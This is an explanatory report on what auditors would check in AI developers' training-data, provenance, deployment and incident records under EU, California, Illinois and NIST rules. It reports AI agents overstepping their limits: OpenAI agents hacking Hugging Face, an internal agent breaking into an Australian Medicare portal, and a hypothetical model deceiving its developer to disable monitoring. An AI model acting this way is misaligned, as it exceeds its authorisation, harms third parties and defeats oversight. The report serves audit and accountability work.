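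Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. The text reproduced by Better Regulation requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. The AI Office, which is the European Commission's AI regulator, and national authorities see this documentation only if they ask for it. *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents: the main design choices and the reasons for them, the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained and filtered it, the number of computing operations, the training time, and the energy used. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also include their evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing.

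Annex XI mostly calls for descriptions, which an auditor would still have to test. A developer can meet the item on computing power by writing down one number, but an auditor would need the job logs to check it. The annex also doesn't mention checkpoint identifiers, release approvals or access logs. The company in the example could have filed accurate Annex XI documentation that included the 31% score without identifying the version tested.

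The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), gives developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its transparency chapter covers the documentation for all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release, so an auditor can see whether a developer rewrote a description after an incident. Article 53 sets no such period, though the Act requires the EU representative of a developer based outside the EU to keep a copy for ten years. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

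Companies that build products on someone else's model receive a separate, less detailed set of documents, subject to trade secret protection. None of these provisions gives a private auditor a right of access. However, an Illinois auditor's right of access would probably cover a file the developer had already prepared for the AI Office.

The EU duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could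 report records that a developer left out of its reply.

### Public summaries are too coarse to audit

Article 53 also requires each developer to publish a summary of its training content on a form the Commission issued in July 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues describe a six-page document in three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model. The second lists data sources, including public and private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The third covers processing, such as the removal of illegal content. Models released since August 2, 2025 need a summary immediately, and older ones need it by August 2, 2027.

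The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and the Act calls for it to be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. A novelist might learn from it that a developer used a collection of pirated books, but an auditor couldn't learn which version of the collection was used in which training run, or whether the developer kept using it after promising to stop.

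California's AB 2013 requires less. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, and they must do so again with each later release, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 subjects the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The summary is public, but the law sets no period for keeping the records behind it. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

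The vagueness came from industry pressure on the bill. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill through the legislature and finds that amendments replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a range. In the first disclosures, according to Goodwin, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset, although Anthropic gave more detail about its methods. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material, a claim that no record could prove false. If Google had written that no model trained after June used a particular dataset, an auditor could check this against the manifests.

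Developers have a reason to be vague. xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets to competitors. Confidential audits would largely resolve this concern, because the auditor could read the full manifest and publish only a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

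### How complete the documentation is

Blankvoort and colleagues looked for published EU summaries in January 2026 and found four, all from smaller developers or open projects, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, on 242 points such as whether the developer had named a contact. The four summaries received between 82.5% and 92.9% for transparency, and Microsoft's document received 33.3%. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it trained on public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

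These scores reflect how fully and clearly a developer filled in the form. The researchers couldn't check the answers against the training data. Bria AI scored 87% partly because it says it uses only licensed data, for which the form requires little information. The search also took place more than six months before enforcement began, so the large developers may behave differently now that they can be fined.

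In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers far more than data, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate public disclosure. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That drop probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, since 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter. But some of the decline was real, as when AI21 Labs published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

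The companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, which an auditor of training records would most want to see. They averaged 15% on the properties of their data, 26% on computing power and 31% on how they acquired data, compared with 69% on release practices, which include change logs and terms of use. Eight of the 13 scored zero on the properties of their data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. An auditor with the data and the tests could investigate this overlap, which matters because a model trained on the answers can get a misleadingly high score. Midjourney and Mistral earned no points for data, computing power and other inputs, but IBM earned every available point, so full disclosure is evidently possible for at least some companies.

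The Index measures what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still keep good records. AI21 Labs, for example, presumably still knows how much computing power it used. Measuring what companies keep would require the internal access that an auditor would have. The first mandatory audits could therefore produce the first good figures on what records companies keep, if auditors report how many of the records they requested existed.

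### Why developers must make the records at the time

A developer that kept poor training records can't reconstruct them from the finished model. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a book from the model doesn't show that the book was absent from the training data. Extracting a passage doesn't prove that it was in the training data either. They cite an experiment in which models completed passages word for word even though the researchers had kept those word sequences out of the training data. Examining the model can't reveal other facts at all, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it.

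Training the model again wouldn't settle the matter either. Web pages change and disappear, so a new crawl would collect different data. Even with identical data, thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. The resulting rounding differences grow over the run, so the second model usually ends up with different weights and a different fingerprint. Retraining the largest models would also be too expensive.

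The training software has to write the essential records as it runs. When a job starts, it should save the code version, the settings, the fingerprint of every data file and the name of the person who launched it. During the run it should log the chip time, each restart, and any data that engineers skip or settings they change, which they sometimes do when training becomes unstable. Each checkpoint needs a fingerprint and a link to the version it came from. The evaluation software should copy that fingerprint into every result, because staff who type it in by hand will eventually attach a score to the wrong model.

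Keeping every checkpoint would be expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes, so hourly checkpoints over a 90-day run would fill about 4,300 terabytes. The fingerprints of all 2,160 checkpoints, at 32 bytes each, would take less space than a typical photograph. But a fingerprint can only identify a file that somebody still has. Developers should therefore keep the fingerprints of all checkpoints and the full weights of every version they tested, approved or released, so that an auditor who doubts a score can have the test run again.

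## How NIST's provenance guidance could serve as audit criteria

An auditor who asks where a dataset came from needs a standard for judging the answer. The EU and California rules mostly require descriptions, and a developer's own framework may not mention data provenance. The best-known American guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It is voluntary and loosely worded, so an auditor can't apply it as it stands, but a law, contract or company policy could turn parts of it into firm requirements.

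### What NIST recommends

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it deals with the risks it finds. The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each briefly describing a desired outcome. GOVERN 1.6, for example, calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions and questions for each subcategory.

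The framework itself contains little about where training data comes from. NIST writes that "maintaining the provenance of training data" can help with transparency and accountability, as can tracing a system's decisions back to parts of that data, but it does not ask anyone to keep a record. It adds that copyright may apply to the data. The Playbook goes further, though its suggestions are scattered across the pages for all four functions, including *Govern* and *Measure*.

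| Subcategory | What the Playbook suggests |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.4 | Documentation policies that cover the training data and the system's dependencies |
| GOVERN 1.6 | An inventory of AI systems, with items such as source code links and data dictionaries |
| GOVERN 6.1 | Policies on what the organisation should know about the training data of systems it gets from others |
| MAP 2.2 | A record of the upstream data and AI systems on which this one depends |
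| MAP 2.3 | A process for tracing the lineage of training and test data, and a record of how staff selected, labelled and cleaned training data |
| MAP 4.1 | An inventory of third-party models, data, software and hardware |
| MEASURE 2.8 | Histories and audit logs, and a record of decisions to go ahead or stop |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Pre-trained models listed in the inventory and monitored |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Tracking of changes to datasets, such as deletions that people have requested |
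| MANAGE 4.3 | Version history, and a database of system changes with the reason for each |

The Playbook's most detailed wording on data lineage, the chain of sources and changes that produced a dataset, is a question in MEASURE 2.9. NIST asks how an organisation has documented its data's provenance, "including sources, origins, transformations, augmentations, labels, dependencies, constraints, and metadata". This list is a good starting point for an auditor. But the question is optional and sets no requirement, so a company could truthfully answer that it has documented none of these things and still be using the Playbook as NIST intended.

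### Three meanings of provenance

NIST's guidance deals with three kinds of provenance, and good evidence about one may not help an auditor assess the others. For a company that sells an AI image generator, training-data provenance covers which websites or photo agencies the training pictures came from, what rights the company had to use them, and how it filtered them. Component provenance covers the parts that other organisations supplied. If the company started from a free downloaded model, an auditor would want to know who made that model, which version the company took, and whether anyone had altered it. Content provenance covers the pictures the generator produces and whether a viewer can tell that AI made them.

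In July 2024 NIST published a supplement called the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). Its advice on provenance is mainly about content. It discusses watermarks, which are patterns in a picture, sound or text that software can detect, and metadata, which is information attached to a file, such as the name of the program that made it. Both can help a newspaper work out whether a photograph is genuine.

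An auditor can't learn from a watermark or metadata what data a model was trained on. An image generator adds its watermark when it produces a picture, and the watermark is the same whether the company trained on licensed photographs or stolen ones. Metadata might identify the model and the date, but not the millions of pictures used to train the model. An auditor would need to test a different control to check the training data.

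Content metadata can help a little when a developer collects data. If a photograph arrives with a signed record naming the photographer, the developer can copy the name into its own files. If the record shows that AI made the picture, the developer can leave it out of the training set. But many files never had such a record, and websites often strip metadata from uploaded pictures.

A few of the Profile's actions cover training data. myctrl.tools' *Map 2*, a third-party listing of them, includes one on practices for determining "data origin and content lineage" and another on documenting how a system relies on upstream data sources. The Profile also suggests policies for documenting the origin and history of training data, balanced against a company's wish to keep its training methods secret. Anyone who wants an audit of training data should name these actions, because an audit based on the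 Profile as a whole would focus mostly on content.

The origin of a component and the origin of training data are hard to separate, because a company that builds on someone else's model also depends on data it never saw. NIST warns that pre-trained models often have undisclosed origins, and the Playbook suggests treating a supplier that hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. An auditor would therefore accept "the supplier wouldn't tell us" as an inventory entry only if someone at the company then decided whether to use the model anyway and recorded why.

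### From suggestions to tests

A suggestion can serve as an audit criterion only if it has a record the developer must keep, a test the auditor can perform, and a condition for passing. The table supplies these for three of the Playbook's suggestions.

| Suggestion | Required record | Auditor's test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the lineage of training data (MAP 2.3) | For each dataset, its source, the date and terms on which the developer got it, each filtering step, and the hash of the final file | Take a sample of the files that the training job read and follow each one back to its source | Complete records for datasets that supply at least 95% of training tokens, and no false entry in the sample |
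| Track changes such as requested deletions (MANAGE 4.1) | The date of each request, the files affected, and the hash of each corrected file | Pick 25 requests and search the data used in later runs for the deleted material | No deleted material in any run that began more than 30 days after the request |
| Identify pre-trained models in the inventory (MANAGE 3.2) | Supplier, version, hash, licence, and what the supplier disclosed about its training data | Compare the hash of the model from which training started with the inventory and the supplier's published hash | All three hashes match for every run |

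NIST specifies none of these numbers, so whoever adopts the criterion has to choose them. That choice matters more than the reference to NIST, because the same Playbook action could be the basis for a lineage rule with a 50% threshold or a 95% threshold.

The wording of a criterion can also determine whether a developer passes. Suppose a photographer asks a developer to remove 300 pictures. The developer deletes them from the dataset where it found them, logs the change and calculates a new hash. Forty of the pictures are also in a dataset bought from another company, and the next model trains on those copies. The developer would pass a criterion that only required it to correct the file named in the request, but it would fail the condition in the table, which is tested by searching for the deleted material wherever it appears. This search takes more work than comparing hashes, especially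 if it has to find cropped or resized copies.

The hash comparison for pre-trained models takes much less work, but the auditor learns less from it. If all three hashes match, the developer started from the model the supplier published. The auditor still knows only what the supplier chose to disclose about that model's training data.

### 94% of the datasets, 70% of the tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,000 datasets. The developer has complete origin records for 940 of the datasets, but the other 60 supply 3 trillion of the tokens.

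Coverage by count = 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94%

Coverage by tokens = 7 trillion ÷ 10 trillion = 70%

The undocumented datasets average 50 billion tokens, and the documented ones about 7.4 billion. One possible reason is that a small dataset from a publisher comes with a contract and an invoice, while a huge collection of web pages may have passed through three teams over four years with nobody responsible for its paperwork.

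The auditor's conclusion depends on the criterion. If the developer's policy requires a record for every dataset, the developer has broken it 60 times. If it requires records for 90% of datasets, the developer has complied, but if it requires records for 90% of tokens, the developer has missed the target by 20 percentage points. If the policy commits the developer to documenting "most" training data, the developer has complied on either measure, which is a good reason not to accept "most" in a criterion. Whatever the policy, the auditor should object if the developer announces that it has documented the origin of "94% of its training data", because most readers would take this to mean 94% of the text.

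The auditor couldn't conclude that the 60 datasets contain anything illegal or dangerous, because the developer may have had every right to use them and simply kept poor records. The auditor also couldn't conclude that the other 940 records are true, since a record can be complete but false.

The same gap between datasets and tokens affects sampling. An auditor who picked 50 datasets at random would expect to find three without records, and might think the problem minor. An auditor who picked 50 tokens at random and looked up the dataset behind each one would expect 15 to come from datasets without records. Picking by tokens better reflects what the model learned from, although the auditor would see few of the small datasets.

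A breakdown of the undocumented data may be more useful to the developer than either percentage. Suppose one web crawl accounts for 2.5 trillion of the 3 trillion undocumented tokens. Documenting it would raise coverage from 70% to 95% by tokens, but only to 94.1% by count. A developer judged by count would have good reason to start with the other 59 datasets, which are easier to document.

Token coverage also needs defining, because developers often train on good data more than once. A 20-billion-token collection of textbooks used four times could count as 20 billion tokens or 80 billion. Counting the repeats seems better, because they affect the model. Size is also a poor measure of risk, since a set of virology papers might make up 0.01% of the training mix and still matter more for biological weapons risk than a trillion tokens of news. A sensible criterion would set a high threshold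 for token coverage and also require a full record of every dataset on listed sensitive subjects, however small.

"Complete" also needs a definition. If a one-line entry reading "public web pages, 2025" counts as a complete record, the developer could reach 100% coverage with little effort.

### Can an auditor use voluntary guidance?

A sceptic could object that NIST never meant its guidance to serve as audit criteria. Organisations may choose which categories to use, and NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". A developer that followed five of the Playbook's suggestions and ignored the rest could still claim to use the framework, and an auditor would have no firm basis for disagreeing. The subcategories also describe outcomes so broadly that two competent auditors could reach different results. One might accept a two-page summary as proof that a company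 had "documented" its data selection, while the other might insist on a record for each dataset.

This is a good objection to auditing a company against the whole framework, but a much weaker one to a rule that borrows from the framework and adds the missing detail. Suppose a hospital is buying a diagnostic model. If the contract only requires the supplier to "align with the NIST AI RMF", an auditor can say little about whether the supplier has complied. The contract could instead require the supplier to record the source, date of acquisition, licence terms and filtering steps for every dataset that provides more than 0.1% of the training tokens. The auditor could then check each item, and the hospital could enforce the requirement through its contract even though NIST's guidance is voluntary.

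A developer can bind itself in the same way by putting such a rule in its frontier AI framework. Illinois will require large developers to follow their frameworks from 2028. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department could perhaps impose the rule more widely through its minimum requirements for frameworks.

State legislatures have already referred to NIST's guidance, but in general terms. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A 2025 Montana law requires organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to consider guidance such as NIST's when they write their risk policies. Colorado's AI Act, as originally passed in 2024, included NIST's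 framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among the criteria for judging whether a deployer's risk policy was reasonable.

None of these laws singles out the origin of training data. The Texas law is a particularly poor model for a provenance audit because its defence names the Profile, which emphasises content. A company with excellent watermarks and weak data records might persuade a court that it had substantially complied.

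Private bodies have started to connect the guidance to specific controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches items in the Profile with controls in the organisation's own catalogue. This could save work for a company that already uses the catalogue for security. But a match doesn't show how much evidence is enough, so the company and its auditor would still need to agree on tests and thresholds.

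### NIST's draft documentation standard

NIST is also preparing a document that would suit auditors better, because it distinguishes the required contents of documentation from the recommended ones. In March 2025 the agency announced its "zero drafts" project, in which it writes early versions of AI standards and hands them to the private-sector committees that normally develop them. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), published that September, NIST asked for views on what dataset and model documentation should include and which items should be required. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a full draft, followed in July 2026.

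The draft contains one template for datasets and another for models. It is voluntary, but a company that claims to conform must meet every requirement. The basic dataset template requires only enough information to identify the dataset. It recommends a field on composition and provenance, meaning what the dataset contains and how it was built. Anyone can add detail to a template through a "profile", and the draft includes a default profile that makes this field compulsory.

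That requirement is easy to meet. Under the draft's rules, a compulsory field must contain something relevant, but not any particular item unless the profile also requires it. A developer could write "text from public websites and licensed publishers" and conform. The default profile recommends describing the data sources, but treats the number of tokens, the method of acquisition and the chain of custody (who has held the data) as optional. The developer in the earlier example could therefore publish conforming documents for all 1,000 datasets, and nobody could calculate from them that its coverage was 70%.

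The default profile is also weaker for private data, because it requires a version identifier and release date only if people outside the organisation can access the dataset. Frontier developers rarely release their training data, so both items would usually be optional for the datasets that an auditor most needs to tell apart. A signed list of file hashes, which would identify a dataset much more reliably, is always optional.

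Most of these choices are reasonable for public documents. Amironesei and Dunietz advise companies to leave out proprietary information and expect internal documentation to be more thorough. They also recommend that staff document their work throughout development and consider writing internal records at milestones. An auditor would value those records, but a company can conform to the templates without them.

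The draft allows for stricter rules, because a profile can make optional items compulsory and a certification scheme can require items that the standard only recommends. An audit profile for frontier training data could require token counts, acquisition methods, chain of custody and signed hashes, and a law or contract could then cite that profile. This is probably the most practical way to get audit criteria from NIST's work, because the draft already defines the fields and sets rules for claiming conformity. A company must state whether it conforms to the basic templates or to a particular profile, so it couldn't honestly claim to meet a strict profile if it had met only the basic templates. The auditor would still have to check the entries against purchase contracts and job logs.

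The standard may arrive too late for the first Illinois audits in 2028, because international standards usually take several years. NIST took comments until September 16, 2026, and plans to send a final version to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the main international body for AI standards. If that body takes up the proposal, its other members can change it, and NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". A legislature that needs criteria sooner could copy the fields it wants from the July draft.

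### Revisions and a proposed template

NIST is also revising the framework itself, according to a notice on the online edition of its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics directly concerns training-data records, so the passages most useful to an auditor may well remain. Advice on content provenance is at greater risk of removal, since one of its main purposes is to counter misinformation.

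Anyone who adopts the guidance as a criterion should therefore specify a version. Suppose a contract requires a supplier to follow "the current NIST Playbook", and in June NIST deletes the action on data lineage. The auditor would have to decide whether the supplier still needed lineage records in the second half of the year. The parties could avoid the dispute by copying the action into the contract. Texas could face the same problem because it refers to the most recent version of the Profile.

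Section 123 of the Great American AI Act draft would require NIST to run a pilot program to create another template, this one for documenting AI models and their associated data. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists fields such as the model's name, developer, release date, training data cutoff, supported languages and terms of service. These would mostly help customers compare products. A training data cutoff shows when the data ends but not where it came from. The list is not exhaustive, so if the section became law, NIST could add the fields for data sources and processing that it has already drafted.

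## What an auditor would check in deployment records

A developer finishes most of its training records by the time it releases a model, but deployment records keep growing for as long as anyone uses the model, and usually more than one organisation holds them. For example, if an employer buys software to screen job applications, an auditor trying to explain a rejection needs the software company's records of which model was running and the employer's records of whom it rejected.

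### Who holds which records

| Record | Usual holder | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions served | Developer | Which model was running on a given date, and whether anyone had approved it |
| Safeguard settings | Developer | Whether the filters the company advertises were on, and for which customers |
| Monitoring alerts | Developer | Whether staff opened each alert, and how long they took |
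| Internal use | Developer | What its own staff and agents did with unreleased models |
| Incident files | Either or both | When each company knew, what it decided and whom it told |
| Inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the software | What the system received and produced |
| Purpose of use | Deployer | Whether the deployer used the system as its instructions allow |
| Human decisions and overrides | Deployer | Who reviewed each result, and how often they disagreed with it |
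| Complaints | Deployer | Whether reports of a fault ever reached the developer |

Deployment records need a separate history of changes to settings, because these can change a system's behaviour while the model stays the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how, in May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Grok then began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa when users asked about other things. A fingerprint of the model's weights would have been identical before and after the change. Ezell and colleagues therefore want change logs to cover the surrounding software as well as the model.

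### Tracing one rejected job application

Suppose a woman in Lyon applies for a job on March 3, 2028. The employer's software gives her 41 points out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, and she receives a rejection that evening. The auditor starts with the employer's log entry. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide that such an entry usually includes a unique identifier, the time, the model version and its configuration, the input, the output and the user. For software that helps decide promotions, the guide's example adds the candidate's profile, the assessors' comments and the justification for the final decision.

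A log entry might show that a recruiter confirmed the software's rejection of an applicant at 4:10 p.m. An auditor checking the surrounding entries might find that the same recruiter confirmed 240 rejections in 20 minutes, or one every five seconds. A human approved each decision, but nobody can read an application in five seconds. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that deployers often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The auditor would also count how often the recruiter overrode the software. If the recruiter never did so in 3,000 cases, the review was probably a formality.

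The auditor would next check the notice. The European Commission's *Article 26* text of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to tell people when a high-risk system in a listed field, such as employment, makes or helps make decisions about them. The employer needs a record of the wording it used on March 3 and evidence that this applicant received it, and a screenshot of today's careers page would prove neither.

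Nobody can establish which version of the model scored the applicant. The employer's log lists the model as "screening-v3", which is a product name. Between March 1 and March 5, the software company was replacing the model behind that name and sent half of all requests to the new one. Its own log shows which model handled each request, but identifies requests by number rather than applicant name, and the employer never saved the numbers. Matching the times might help, but the software company handled 40 requests from this employer in the same minute.

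The fix is easy if the companies set it up in advance. The software company returns the request number with every score, and the employer stores it. The employer's contract should also give its auditor access to the software company's matching entries. If the software company built its product on another developer's general-purpose model, it needs the same arrangement with that developer, or the auditor won't be able to trace scores to that developer's records.

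### Six-month logs and yearly audits

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers for the logs they control. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

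None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU extended the deadlines in an amending regulation published on July 24, 2026. According to another firm, Garrigues, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in fields such as education and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as toys.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, requires logs to capture events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring software, so a hiring log could arguably comply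 without naming the recruiter.

The retention period is a bigger problem for a yearly audit. Suppose the employer deletes each entry after exactly six months, and an auditor arrives on February 1, 2029 to examine the entries for 2028. Those from January through July, including the March 3 rejection, will already be gone, and more will be deleted during the audit. If the audit lasts until the end of April, the employer would have to keep entries for 16 months to preserve the whole year.

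The employer could keep records for the six-month minimum and still break the Act, because the retention period must also suit the system's purpose. For hiring software, a sensible period would run at least until the deadline for a rejected applicant to bring a discrimination claim, though the Act doesn't spell this out. The Act also doesn't require employers to have yearly audits, but a contract or a local rule, such as New York City's on hiring tools, might.

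An auditor could avoid most of the loss by collecting a sample every quarter. More frequent visits would also help with a problem Brundage and colleagues raise, that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automated monitoring for the things that change fastest, plus extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents.

### When the company knew, and what it called the event

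To check incident records, the auditor has to establish when the company knew about an event, how it classified the event, and when it told anyone.

A company often knows about an incident before the date on its incident form. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. For example, an engineer might write on Tuesday morning that a model has deceived the company to disable its monitoring, with serious consequences for safety. A committee classifies this as a critical incident the following Monday, and the company reports it on Thursday. Counting from Monday, the company thinks it met the deadline. If Tuesday's message contained enough facts, however, the deadline passed on Friday and the report was six days late. An auditor who read only the committee's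 minutes would miss the late report.

Alerts that nobody acted on are harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI took public responsibility after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. An auditor would check whether anyone had read those signals at the time. An unread alert suggests weak monitoring, but if someone read and dismissed it, the company may have already known enough to act.

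How an event is classified can determine whether outsiders ever hear of it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that it had regarded an incident involving a wiki as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. On September 16, 2026, the company published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six incident reports. An auditor could use this framework as criteria and test both the events that staff classified as incidents and those they did not. If staff had closed 394 of 400 alerts as minor, the auditor would learn more from rereading 60 of the closed alerts than from checking the six that became incidents.

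Outsiders can't do these checks from published material. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR found that the public descriptions often gave too little information to grade an incident with confidence, and it couldn't rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or chosen not to disclose.

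Reporting delays are the easiest part to measure, provided the records show when the organization learned of an incident and when it reported it. Australian government auditors measured these delays at Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches over seven financial years, 117 of them 50 or more days after it became aware of the breach.

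### The Medicare breach

In September 2026 Services Australia received late notice of a breach that had happened in June. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

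| Australian Eastern time | What happened | What an auditor would request |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Its instructions and a log of every command |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | The incident file with its full edit history |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public | Drafts, approvals and the reason for choosing that address |
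| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep | The inbox log |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | Its test results |

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the breach to June 18. Both dates are right, because it was still the afternoon of June 18 in New York when the breach happened. An auditor checking whether a 72-hour deadline was met could easily get it wrong if OpenAI's logs and the agency's didn't state their time zones.

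The notice came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so an auditor would ask why monitoring hadn't caught it and when the review first found it. The security team then had the incident on file for at least 29 days before the notice. For that period, the auditor would check who decided when to notify the agency and look for any reason recorded at the time. The public documents don't settle the questions about either period.

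The auditor would also compare the email with the agent's log. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of program files, listed other files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The government also said that nobody's personal information had been accessed. But Fortune reports that officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22, twelve days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice.

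OpenAI did not necessarily break a US reporting law. The Illinois Act was not yet in force, and most of its categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover certain other OpenAI incidents. Even without a legal deadline, an auditor could compare the 29 days with whatever OpenAI had promised in its own policy at the time.

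### What agent logs need to add

An AI agent works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. In the Medicare case, a log of only the opening request and the final answer would have shown a question about medical spending and perhaps a report on the subject, but not the break-in that happened between them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a log should record for each tool call. The main items are the instruction behind the call, the permission in force and its limits, the tool's input and output, who delegated the task to whom, and whether an automatic rule or a person allowed the step. Here is such an entry for a company's purchasing agent.

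| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Ask suppliers about late deliveries |
| Delegated by | Head of purchasing |
| Permission | Read the delivery database and email listed suppliers, until 6 p.m. |
| Tool call | Email to a supplier at 10:04 a.m., with a contract attached |
| Decision | Allowed automatically |

The agent had permission to send the email but not to open contracts for this task. The finance director had asked the same agent to summarise contracts that morning, so it was allowed to read them for that purpose. Either the agent carried a file from one task into the other, or the finance director asked it to send the contract. If the log left out who delegated each step, the entries would be the same in both cases, and every step would look authorised.

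*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that this problem is general. Ordinary audit logs, even combined with traces of which step caused which, can't always show which actions belonged to which delegated task. The paper proposes a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches the delegation to each call as it happens, since an auditor can't add this information afterwards.

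*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that logs often record an agent's action as if the user had performed it, and recommends separate identifiers for the two. Missing approvals are another common gap. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a dashboard can display every prompt and tool name and still fail an audit because it omits approvals or callers' identities. *Right to History* (2026) cites LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, which can pause an agent but keeps no verifiable history of the pause. An auditor would have to take the company's word that someone had approved the next step.

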